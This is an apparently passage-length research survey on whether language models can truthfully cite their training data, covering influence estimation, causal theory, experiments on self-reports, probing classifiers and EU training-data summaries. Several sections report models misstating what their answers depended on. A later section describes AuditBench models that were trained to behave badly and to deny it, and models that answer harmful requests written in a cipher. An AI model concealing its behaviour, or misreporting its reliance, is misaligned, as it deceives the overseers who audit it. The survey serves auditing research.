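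Redundancy also makes it risky to choose sources by their individual scores alone. In a simulation with ten groups, Bai and Zhi found that the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 groups on average. A method that took account of what it had already chosen covered 9.7. Similarly, an answer with ten claims could have ten citations and still leave several claims without a source if some of the cited documents repeat one another.

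### Estimating the effect of a group

Researchers usually estimate the influence of a group of documents by adding up the documents' individual influence scores. For redundant documents, this sum is too small. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related examples often have a much larger effect as a group than the sum of their individual effects. When a model needs all of the documents in the group, the sum is too large, as in the last column of the table.

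Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples:

effect of removing S ≈ Σ I(i) + ½ Σ K(i, j)

I(i) is the ordinary influence estimate for example i. K(i, j) measures how similarly removing i and removing j would affect the loss, and the second sum covers every ordered pair in S, including each example paired with itself. If three identical documents each have I = 0.01 and every pair has K = 0.02, the estimate for removing one document is 0.01 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.02. The estimate for removing all three is 0.03 + ½ × 9 × 0.02 = 0.12, which is six times as much. Adding only the ordinary influence estimates would give 0.03.

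To test this, they removed groups of similar examples from six small machine-learning tasks, retrained the models from scratch and measured the change in average test loss. They then compared the groups' ranking by estimated change with their ranking by measured change. The new estimate did better than the usual sum on all six tasks, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. The usual sum did well on one task with handwritten digits but was close to useless on the harder ones.

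The largest model in that test was a small image classifier. Heo and colleagues also used their method with Llama-3.1-8B, but to choose training data, not to predict the effect of removing it. From about 270,000 examples, they picked 5 per cent for each of seven tasks. The model trained on their selection scored 66.9 on average, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, which ignore overlap.

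The pairwise term would probably not help with a well-learned fact. It uses the same gradients as the ordinary score, so it probably also shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the date, even if removing all the documents would make the model lose the answer.

### "The model read the town history first"

Philosophers have discussed redundant causes for decades. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis begins with a version of the removal test, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He then counts as a cause anything that leads to the effect through a chain of such steps. This lets him deal with *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator, one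 of whom holds back after seeing the other fire. The dictator would have died either way, but only the assassin who fired caused his death.

*Overdetermination*, as when two bullets hit at once, has no such asymmetry. Lewis set these cases aside in 1973 because he lacked "firm naive opinions about them". In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he wrote that "both or neither must count as causes." If the three lighthouse documents are like the two bullets, there is no more reason to cite the town history than either of the other two.

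But suppose the model trained on the town history early and already gave "1887" a probability of 0.99 when it reached the encyclopedia entry. The entry then changed the parameters very little, although it would have taught the model the date if the town history had been missing. This looks like preemption. In Lewis's terms, the middle of the chain is the trace of the town history that remained in the parameters after training on the entry. That trace would not exist without the town history. If no later document gives the date, the model would not answer 1887 without the trace, because training on the entry is already over.

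The model could have learned the date from the town history, with the encyclopedia only repeating it, even though the model would still know the date if either document were removed. A citation to the town history would then fail the retraining test but still name the document the model learned from. The removal formula compares only finished models, so it cannot show which document that was.

However, the claim that a document "only repeated" a fact needs evidence. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence supports this. For the lighthouse, the evidence might be saved copies of the model in which the probability of "1887" jumps after training on the town history and is already high before training on the entry. In many cases there would be no such jump. If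 both documents are in the same batch, neither comes first. The probability might also climb gradually, to 0.3 after the town history, 0.6 after the entry and 0.8 after the newspaper piece, in which case all three contributed.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Lewis imagines a neuron that fires harder when two others stimulate it than when only one does, and asks whether the harder firing is a different event. Similarly, each document may be necessary for the model to give "1887" a probability of exactly 0.80, although none is necessary for it to answer 1887. Lewis warns against describing effects too finely. A man who eats a big dinner before some poisoned chocolates dies slightly later than he otherwise would, but the dinner did not kill him. Almost any page in the training data could change the probability of "1887" very slightly, but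 readers would not want citations to all of them.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) proposes a different test for an *actual cause*. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if the other factors can be set so that the outcome depends on the event, and if that setting doesn't change the outcome while the event is in place. In the paper's example, two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and each match is a cause of the fire whether one match is enough or the fire needs both. By the same reasoning, each lighthouse document is a cause in every column of the table, since the answer depends on it once enough of the others are missing.

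The full definition also handles preemption if the factors include what the model learned from each document. Without the town history, the answer seems to depend on the encyclopedia entry. But the outcome must also survive when intermediate steps return to their actual values, and the model actually learned nothing from the entry. If the town history is removed and the model still learns nothing from the entry, it no longer answers 1887, so the entry is not a cause. If these intermediate factors are left out, the entry counts as a cause. Halpern accepts that different causal models of the same events can give different verdicts, and thinks people should then argue about which one better describes the world.

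According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Halpern later required the other factors to keep their actual values. Under that version, when one document is enough, no single document is a cause, but the three together are. This version is the closest to the definition of a causal source by removal. The same paper describes Beckers's view that a cause is a necessary member of some set of factors that is enough for the outcome. Under that view, each document is again a cause. Whether the town history caused the answer therefore depends on the definition, but it is no more a cause than the other two documents under any of them, unless it played a different part in training.

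### What a truthful citation could say

A model, or a developer who adds citations to its answers, could describe the sources of the lighthouse date in several ways:

- **One document:** "Source: the town history."
- **A list:** "Sources: the town history, the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece."
- **A minimal sufficient set**, which would have been enough to teach the model the date but would not be if any document were missing from it: "The town history alone would have been enough."
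- **Weighted shares:** "The town history, the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece, one third each."
- **A general statement:** "This date is widely stated."

Copies cause problems for most of these kinds of citation. Suppose the encyclopedia entry appears on 40 websites and two other pages also give the date. A list of ten sources might then consist of ten copies of the entry. The entry gets 40/42 of the credit, or 95 per cent, if each page counts separately, but a third if all the copies count as one document. Both calculations are correct, so weighted shares mean little unless the citation specifies what counts as a document. "Widely stated" is accurate for 42 pages but suggests more independent support than three texts can give. A single citation or a minimal sufficient set avoids the repetition, though the choice of page is arbitrary.

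If the 40 websites reworded the entry instead of copying it, a search for identical text would no longer group them, and someone would have to judge which passages state the same fact. The paraphrases may also affect the model unequally, since one that resembles the user's question might influence it more than the others. Giving each website equal credit would then be wrong. A list of sources could still be full of near-repeats, but a single citation would remain easy to check, because any accurate paraphrase gives the date.

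When documents share a common original, the best evidence for a fact may differ from the causes of the model's answer. Suppose that the encyclopedia and the newspaper both took the date from the town history. The model could still have learned the date from any or all of the three documents, so a list or a set of shares can describe the training correctly. But a reader may mistake it for three independent confirmations, when an error in the town history would make all three wrong. "Widely stated" has the same problem and doesn't name the original. Citing the town history alone shows the evidence better. If the original is the keeper's logbook, which was never in the training data, a good citation has to mention both the logbook and a document that cites it: "The encyclopedia gives this date and cites the keeper's logbook."

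Facts that no document states are the hardest case for a single citation. If the model worked out the date from the harbour notice and the page about the harbour's opening, a reader who opens only the notice will not find a year. Calling the date "widely stated" would be false. Giving each document a share of one half is correct, but doesn't distinguish this case from one in which each document states the date. The minimal sufficient set is the best choice here, as long as the wording makes clear that the date follows from the two documents together. Naming both would still not prove that the model combined them, since the models of Mo and colleagues could usually name both fragments but rarely answer the question. Some inferences don't rest on any small set of documents. A model might guess a writer's native language from thousands of pages about people born in the same country, and it should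 then describe the answer as an inference with no particular source.

Weighted shares have two further drawbacks. First, an exact Shapley value can require a training run for every subset of the documents, which is 8 runs for three documents and more than a million for 20. Second, a reader may confuse a share of the credit with uncertainty. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, but the one with live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all. Similarly, "one third each" could mean that the three documents contributed equally, or that the model learned the date from only one of them and nobody knows which.

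A minimal sufficient set names documents that would have been enough for the model to answer 1887, but a developer who wants to stop that answer needs to know which documents to remove. If any one of three documents is enough, the set contains one document, but the developer has to remove all three. If the model needs all three, the set contains three, but the developer has to remove only one. Hammoudeh and Lowd draw a similar contrast between methods that look for a sufficient set of training examples and methods that look for the most necessary ones. When several examples are equally important, a method that looks for a sufficient set picks one and skips the others as redundant, as a single citation does.

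### One document as an example

People often cite a single source for a fact that many sources give. A historian who names one book for a well-known date does not imply that it is the only book containing that date. Lewis points out that we often call one of many causes "the" cause, and that we may single it out just because it is the one we want to talk about. One book is also quicker to check than a list, and a reader gains little from 40 copies of the same entry. If any one document was enough, the model could have learned the date from the town history alone.

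This defence works as long as the wording presents the book as an example. "The model learned this from the town history" is a causal claim. It may be true if the town history preempted the other sources, but it is misleading if all three had an equal claim to being the cause, and false if the model learned the date only from the newspaper. "See, for example, the town history" is not a claim about training, but it suggests that other sources give the date too, which would be wrong if the town history were the only one.

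A safer wording is "The town history gives this date. The model may have learned it elsewhere." This works whether the documents are copies, paraphrases or drawn from a common original, and nobody needs to know how many of them taught the model the date. The developer can still choose to cite the original, or whichever source is easiest to check. If the model inferred the date, the citation would instead have to name the documents the date follows from. A developer could add the sentence about learning to every self-citation automatically, but a person, or a program with access to the text, still has to check whether the town history gives the date.

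## Whether a model can tell what its answer depended on

Checking a self-citation by retraining takes many training runs, but a researcher can delete a sentence from a prompt and ask again within seconds. Suppose a user writes that the Tarvik lighthouse was probably first lit in 1887, and the model answers 1887. If it gives the same answer without the remark, the remark didn't change the answer. The researcher can then compare this result with the model's own report of whether its answer depended on the remark.

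### Citations that follow the wording

The first tests of this kind used retrieved pages. Wallat and colleagues proposed two conditions that a citation must meet to reflect what the model used. Changing the relevant information in the cited page should lead the model to change its statement or find another basis for it, and adding irrelevant text should not move the citation. They tested the second condition on Command R+ by pasting short phrases from its answers into other pages. The model cited the altered page for the pasted phrase 55 per cent of the time when it had originally cited that page for a different statement, and about as often when the page was relevant but it had not cited it before.

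Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model cited an article about Heath Ledger. They then added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The citation moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases (13 per cent) on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, but in only 3 per cent of cases on questions about other web pages.

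The control shows how easily such a test can mislead. For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, Khan and Bhuyan first counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. The model had cited all of these passages before the change and cited 79 to 90 per cent of them after it, so the pasted words had if anything made citations rarer. Without the earlier figure, 79 to 90 per cent would look like a very high failure rate. When they counted only citations for the sentence that the words came from, the rates were 11 to 20 per cent. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so it is unclear how much of their 55 per cent the pasted phrases caused.

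Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents were also given passages to work with, whereas in training they had searched for their own.

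A moved citation may not be a fault. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happened.

### Removing a suggestion from the prompt

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues asked models directly what their answers had depended on. They gave the models trivia questions together with a piece of information that pointed to one answer, such as a user's tentative suggestion. They then asked each question four more times without it. By their definition, a user's suggestion of 1887 would be:

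- *influential* if the model answers 1887 with the suggestion, but at most once in the four answers without it
- *non-influential* if the model gives another answer despite the suggestion, or answers 1887 at least three times without it
- *unscored* if the model answers 1887 with the suggestion and exactly twice without it

The models were prompted to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". Leaving out an influential suggestion is an omission, and crediting a non-influential one is a false attribution. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always credits the suggestion, never does, or decides at random scores 0.50.

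In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with one correct and one wrong suggestion. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows the scores for six of the models.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
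| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models seldom reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often reported that one had, but almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, so each score is based on only 126 to 396 cases where one did, mostly from questions about common misconceptions.

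A model with a low score may still have the information to do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8 per cent of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. But when the prompt contained an answer key in the system message, where a developer normally puts instructions, it credited the key in 92 per cent of the cases where the key influenced its answer and in none of the cases where it didn't. Some models may be reluctant to credit certain kinds of information, or may interpret the instruction narrowly.

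### Training a model to report influence

The repeated answers can also serve as training data. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) had already used a similar idea, measuring which word in a prompt influenced a prediction most and training the model to name that word. Zhou and colleagues call their method CREDIT. It has four steps:

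1. The model answers a question that comes with outside information, and ends with a line about what it relied on.
2. Four more answers without the information show whether it was influential.
3. A program replaces only the last line, so that it matches the measurement.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 27,498 examples with four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. On a test of 105 new questions with user suggestions, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The share of influential suggestions it omitted fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but false attributions rose from 1 to 14 per cent. The trained model scored 0.79 on the 1,708 questions given to the frontier models, higher than any of those models.

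As a control, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, so that the model learned the format but not which suggestions mattered. That model scored 0.50. They also trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, the text it writes before the final answer. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. Without any training, adding the definition of influence to the instructions gave 0.51.

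The trained model still often credits suggestions that did not change its answer. In a larger set of 500 questions, 21 per cent of the scored suggestions changed the answer. If the model misses 14 per cent of those and wrongly credits 14 per cent of the rest, only about 62 per cent of the suggestions it credits changed its answer.

Some of the apparent success also comes from easy cases. A model that gives a wrong suggested answer usually does so because of the suggestion, so a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scored 0.97 on wrong suggestions in the largest set, compared with 0.86 for the trained Qwen3-8B. On correct suggestions, where the model might have given the same answer anyway, the rule scored 0.57 and the trained model 0.72. The best evidence that the trained model had learned something about dependence comes from the answers that agreed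 with the suggestion. When Zhou and colleagues considered only those answers, the model scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on the three question sets, while the rule can score no better than 0.50.

The skill transferred only partly to kinds of information not in the training examples. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. It barely changed for notes in the system message. When one of these notes gave a wrong answer, the trained model almost always followed it, yet the model credited the notes in only 2 per cent of the cases where they influenced its answer. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting search results, and its score for them fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

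In many of the remaining errors, the model mistook agreement with the information for dependence on it. The trained model made 339 errors in 2,121 responses. Of these, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions, all but three of which involved answers that agreed with the information. In one case, a user suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses. The model gave that number all four times without the suggestion, but when it saw the suggestion, it reported that it would not have given that number otherwise. It made the opposite error when a user suggested that the actor Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model correctly answered Bobby Ewing every time without the suggestion, but after seeing it, answered J.R. Ewing and claimed to have relied on nothing.

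The same confusion could affect self-citations, because a document that states the answer is like a suggestion that agrees with it. A model may cite the document only because it states the answer.

### Prompt or memory

A model's internal activity might be a better guide to what its answer depended on than the model's own report. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's parameters. They chose names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without seeing the passage. They deleted the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the others, so that it had to read them. They then asked the model to complete a sentence with the name and recorded its internal activity.

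The best classifiers scored about 0.95 to 0.96 out of a perfect 1 for each of three models. Classifiers that used only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording helped somewhat, but not enough to explain the result. On two other sets of questions, a linear classifier was right at least 92 per cent of the time.

In this design, the name appears in the prompt in one group and not in the other, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting its presence. To test this, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage that gave the model no reason to choose it. The linear classifier's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex classifier's score fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The linear classifier therefore seems to detect something about the source, but it also relies on whether the answer appears in the prompt.

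Yu and colleagues studied a different question, whether a passage was in the model's training data. Their classifier estimates this by comparing the model's internal states with and without the passage in the prompt. They point out that a model may still read a familiar passage from the prompt, and that a new passage may resemble something it learned in training. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores by no more than 0.06, but on another collection of texts the method did no better than chance. They attribute this to the way that collection was divided, so anyone using the method has to know a good deal about the texts beforehand.

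Neither method can identify which training document an answer came from. Brink and colleagues' classifier has only two categories, prompt and memory, and every training document falls under memory. With Yu and colleagues' method, a developer could put the town history in the prompt and look for signs that the model had trained on it. A positive result would be evidence that the town history was in the training data. But the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper piece could also test positive, and the results would not show which of the three the model learned the date from.

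### Accuracy without introspection

A model may correctly report whether its answer depended on a suggestion without observing anything about how it produced the answer. For example, it could learn that it can usually name the capitals of countries but not minor Olympic skiers, and then report that it relied on the suggestion when the question is about a skier.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well such regularities predict a suggestion's influence. Using answers that adopted a suggestion, they trained a classifier to predict which suggestions had been influential from only the question and the suggested answer. It scored 0.78 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. When the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, it scored 0.91, and the model's statement added only 0.03. The statements are therefore informative,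 but someone who knows the questions well could predict much of what they contain. Zhou and colleagues claim that the model is accurate but do not claim that it introspects.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, makes a more general objection to reports about what a model would do under some change. It calls such a question well-posed only if the change itself, rather than other evidence in the prompt, determines the answer. A model that correctly describes the effects of a change may be using its internal state, or only the prompt, which names the change and may include examples. The paper shows that a process using only the prompt could produce identical reports, so accuracy on one set of prompts can't show that the reports depend on the internal state.

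The experiment altered the internal activity of three open models to make their answers sound joyful, angry, fearful or calm. The researchers then asked each unaltered model what it would say under one of these alterations, and showed it example answers produced under another. In all three models, the examples pulled the reports towards the wrong emotion. The effect was small. In Llama, where it was largest, the reports moved about 14 per cent of what the paper counts as a complete shift. When the models first had to identify correctly where the examples came from, the pull was no longer distinguishable from zero.

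For a self-citation, the equivalent question is whether the model would have answered 1887 if it had not been trained on the town history. A model might answer no because training on the book left a trace in its parameters, or because the question mentions the book. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change the training data. If a second model that never trained on the book also answers no, the first model's answer does not show that it detected the book's influence.

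*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives another reason to vary the prompt. It traced models' statements about themselves through training corpora and 66 saved copies of models from two pretraining runs. When the researchers removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the fine-tuned models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had been trained to. A model's description of itself can therefore change with the format of the prompt even though its parameters stay the same.

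An accurate report is still useful. A user who wants to know whether a model's agreement adds independent support for 1887 needs the report to be right, whatever process produced it. The objection matters when someone relies on the report in new conditions. A model that has learned which facts it usually knows may fail when that pattern changes, and CREDIT did fail on system messages. An accuracy score is therefore good evidence only for questions and prompts like those in the test.

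### Reports about what training changed

Some researchers have trained models to report on their own training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model can report when it learned something. Their model could often name the training stage in which a person had appeared. But the signal reflected the amount of training as well as its timing. When they trained on one group of people for 15 passes instead of 5, that group moved further towards the "recent" end of the scale. A model might therefore mistake a thoroughly learned fact for a recently learned one. Even a correct report of the stage does not show which document mattered, or whether the model would have known the fact without it.

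In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what the models had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to behave in a particular way, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They had chosen the behaviours, so they knew the correct description for each copy. They then trained a single *adapter* to make any of the copies describe its own behaviour. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's parameters, and they could add this one to any copy.

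They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have learned to behave badly in a particular way and to deny it. An AI investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) used an earlier adapter of this kind to summarise new knowledge as well as behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the goal as faithfully describing how fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour.

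These reports describe the result of training rather than its source. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues used models that would answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Reports produced with the adapter often revealed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. They explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to write. Similarly, a model might report a date it learned in fine-tuning but be unable to name the document, if training never taught it to produce the title.

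### From the prompt to the training data

The definition of influence applies to training data almost unchanged. A document replaces the suggestion, and answers from models retrained without that document replace the four repeated answers. The same two kinds of error are possible.

If a model can't report the effect of a sentence in its prompt, there is some reason to doubt that it can report the effect of a document from its training, because the sentence is still in its input when it writes its report and the document is not. But the frontier models' poor scores don't set an upper limit, since CREDIT greatly improved a much smaller model. Whether similar training would work for documents depends on whether researchers can obtain the right answers to train on.

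Labelling whether an answer depended on a suggestion in the prompt takes little compute. One extra answer, generated without the suggestion, reproduces most of the labels that Zhou and colleagues got from four. Doing the same for a document takes at least one new training run, and often many more because runs differ by chance.

Fine-tuning could partly avoid this cost. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of documents, the original model's answers show what it would say without any of them. To find out which document mattered, the developer could fine-tune separate copies, each without one of the documents, much as Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies with different behaviours. No published study appears to have used such comparisons to train a model to name its sources. Success with a few invented documents would also not show that the model could name its sources from pretraining,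 which involves older facts and far more documents.

Attribution is harder when there are many candidate documents. Zhou and colleagues put only one to three pieces of information in a prompt. Suppose a developer asked an equally accurate model about 1,000 documents in turn, only one of which had been necessary for the answer. The model would have an 86 per cent chance of crediting the right document, but with a false attribution rate of 14 per cent, it would also wrongly credit about 140 others, so fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it credited would be correct. Asking for a single title would shorten the list, but the model would still have to distinguish the necessary document from the other plausible ones.

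Redundancy also changes what the right answer is. In the experiments with prompts, "none" means that the model would have given the answer from its own knowledge. But that knowledge comes from training, so the answer must have depended on something in the training data. Suppose the model could have learned the date from the town history, the encyclopedia or the newspaper alone. A developer who removed them one at a time would label all three as non-influential. A model trained on those labels would correctly deny needing any particular one of them, although it needed at least one. To label the dependence correctly, the developer would have to remove, as a group, all the documents from which the model could have learned the date, and the model would have to learn to name that group instead of a single title.

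## What model-reported sources can be used for

Some uses of a self-citation don't depend on where the model learned its answer. A reader who wants to check when the Tarvik lighthouse was first lit needs only one document that gives the date, so a citation to one helps even if the model learned the date elsewhere. But a developer who wants to keep the next model from learning the date needs to find every document that could teach it, so the same citation can mislead them.

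| Use | What the user needs | Value of a self-citation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim | A supporting document | Suffices, once someone has opened the document and found the claim |
| Showing that an answer copies a text | The text, to compare with the answer | Helps to find the text |
| Showing that a developer trained on a work | Recorded provenance | Helps as a lead, misleads as proof |
| Listing the training data | The complete record | Misleads, because the model never names most of the documents |
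| Paying authors for their contribution | Each document's causal share | Misleads, because one title gets all the credit |
| Tracing a fault to a dataset | The dataset that caused it | A dataset tag helps to decide where to look first |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | A set of documents whose removal removes the ability | Helps to find some of them, misleads a developer who removes only those |

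Shaier and colleagues had the first of these uses in mind when they proposed that models should cite their training data. They suggest requiring developers to provide such evidence in some circumstances. But they warn that people tend to trust a statement more when it has a citation, and that few will look up every source. A self-citation that nobody opens can therefore make a wrong answer look as if someone had checked it.

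### Copyright and payment

Many copyright questions about language models are about whether a text was copied, not whether it caused the model's answer. In the European Union, publishers can reserve their rights in a machine-readable form to stop others from copying their texts for data mining. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Suppose the publisher of the town history reserved its rights and a developer copied the book anyway. The publisher's complaint would be about the copying, so it wouldn't matter that the model could have learned 1887 from the encyclopedia.

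To support that complaint, the publisher needs evidence that the book was in the training data, and the model's own citation may be only weak evidence. An auditor could measure its strength by testing the model on books already known to be in or out of the training data. Suppose that, when asked about the books' contents, the model cites 60 per cent of those it trained on and 40 per cent of similar books it knows only from catalogues and reviews. If the chance that the developer used the town history was 50 per cent beforehand, a citation raises it only to 60 per cent. If the model instead cites just 5 per cent of the books it did not train on, a citation raises the chance to 92 per cent.

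Other disputes concern what a model reproduces. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which involved a German music rights organisation, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that memorised song lyrics were infringing copies when a model reproduced them. Anyone can compare the output with the lyrics, so such a claim doesn't need the model to name its source. The judge in George Harrison's case likewise compared the two songs. It is unclear how much weight a court would give to a self-citation.

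Causes do matter if a developer promises to pay authors according to how much their work contributed to an answer. The developer would then need to know each document's share of the credit. If any one of the three lighthouse documents was enough to produce the answer, each gets a third. But if the model cites the town history four times out of five because its title contains "Tarvik", and the developer pays by citation, that book's author would get 80 per cent of the money. Authors would also have a reason to choose titles that models tend to cite. A fixed fee for each book avoids both problems, because the developer only has to record which books it used.

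### The EU's public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model, including open-source models. Developers must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary covers:

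- the types of content, such as text or video, and the approximate amount of each
- the large public datasets that the developer used, with descriptions of other public and private ones
- the names of the crawlers that collected web pages, the period of collection, a description of the content and the top 10 per cent of the domains (small companies can list fewer)
- any use of synthetic data, or of data from people who use the developer's services
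- the processing of the data, including the removal of illegal content

The summary is much less detailed than a list of documents, partly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. If the town history came from a small local website, that site might not be in the top 10 per cent of domains. Even if it were, the summary would not have to name the book or connect it with an answer.

Developers have to fill in the template from their own records, and no item on the Commission's list depends on what a model reports about itself. A self-citation seems to give a particular title for a particular answer, which the summary does not. Still, leaving self-citations out seems sensible, since a regulator can check a summary against the developer's files but has no file to check a self-citation against.

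Developers of new models have had to publish summaries of their training content since 2 August 2025, and those with older models have until 2 August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four by January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss summary scored 93 per cent for transparency. A similar document about Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which Microsoft had not presented as an official summary, scored 33 per cent.

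A summary may also leave out most of the data a model learned from. A company that modifies someone else's model only has to describe the data it used for the modification. SpeakLeash's Bielik, for example, is a modified Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. A user trying to find where Bielik learned a fact could therefore look up SpeakLeash's data but not Mistral's.

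The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. European regulators can now question developers directly, but the public still has only the summaries.

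### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it without asking the model for a source. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, searches quickly because its index of the training text is sorted, like a dictionary. It finds phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training text and keeps the longest ones with the rarest words. It then ranks the documents containing those phrases by the words they share with the question and answer. GPT-4o graded the results for relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked documents averaged 1.82, so even the first result was often only moderately relevant.

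Searching an index like this can show whether a text was in the training data, which a self-citation can't. If the index contains the text of the town history, the book was in the training data. If a search for several of the book's distinctive sentences finds nothing, the developer almost certainly did not train on the original text.

Exact matching works less well when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method at ranking the true source, on a scale where 100 means the source always comes first. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many other documents also contain.

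Li and colleagues designed DataDignity to test searches that have to cope with different wording. They asked their nine models about the invented articles from the training data, then compared how well eleven ordinary search methods and a ranker they had trained could find the documents supporting each answer. A method succeeded if it placed the right article, or an accurate rewrite of it, among its top ten. They trained the ranker on answers paired with their sources and tested it only on articles they had left out of its training.

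| How they asked the question | Best search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones, and a key to decode them | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The comparison favors ordinary search, because Li and colleagues chose the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and type of question. The trained ranker still did better on average, but it needs many answers whose sources are already known, and an auditor of a commercial model seldom has these. Even with the ranker, an auditor who read ten documents for every answer would miss the source nearly half the time, and more than four times out of five when the question was indirect.

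Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They offer their methods for finding documents that people can then review, and do not want a program to assign legal responsibility. The same caution should apply to self-citations. Li and colleagues did not include these in their comparison, so it is unclear whether a model trained to cite would find the right article more often than the ranker.

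Both kinds of search require the training data, and Hohensinner and colleagues point out that large developers mostly keep theirs secret. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose developer allowed access to this data. Without that access, an outside auditor may have little evidence besides the model's answers and the sources it names.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers filter out text about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, before they train a model. Removing a harmless page by mistake does little damage, because other pages probably contain the same information, but a hazardous page that the filter misses may teach the model everything the developer tried to keep out.

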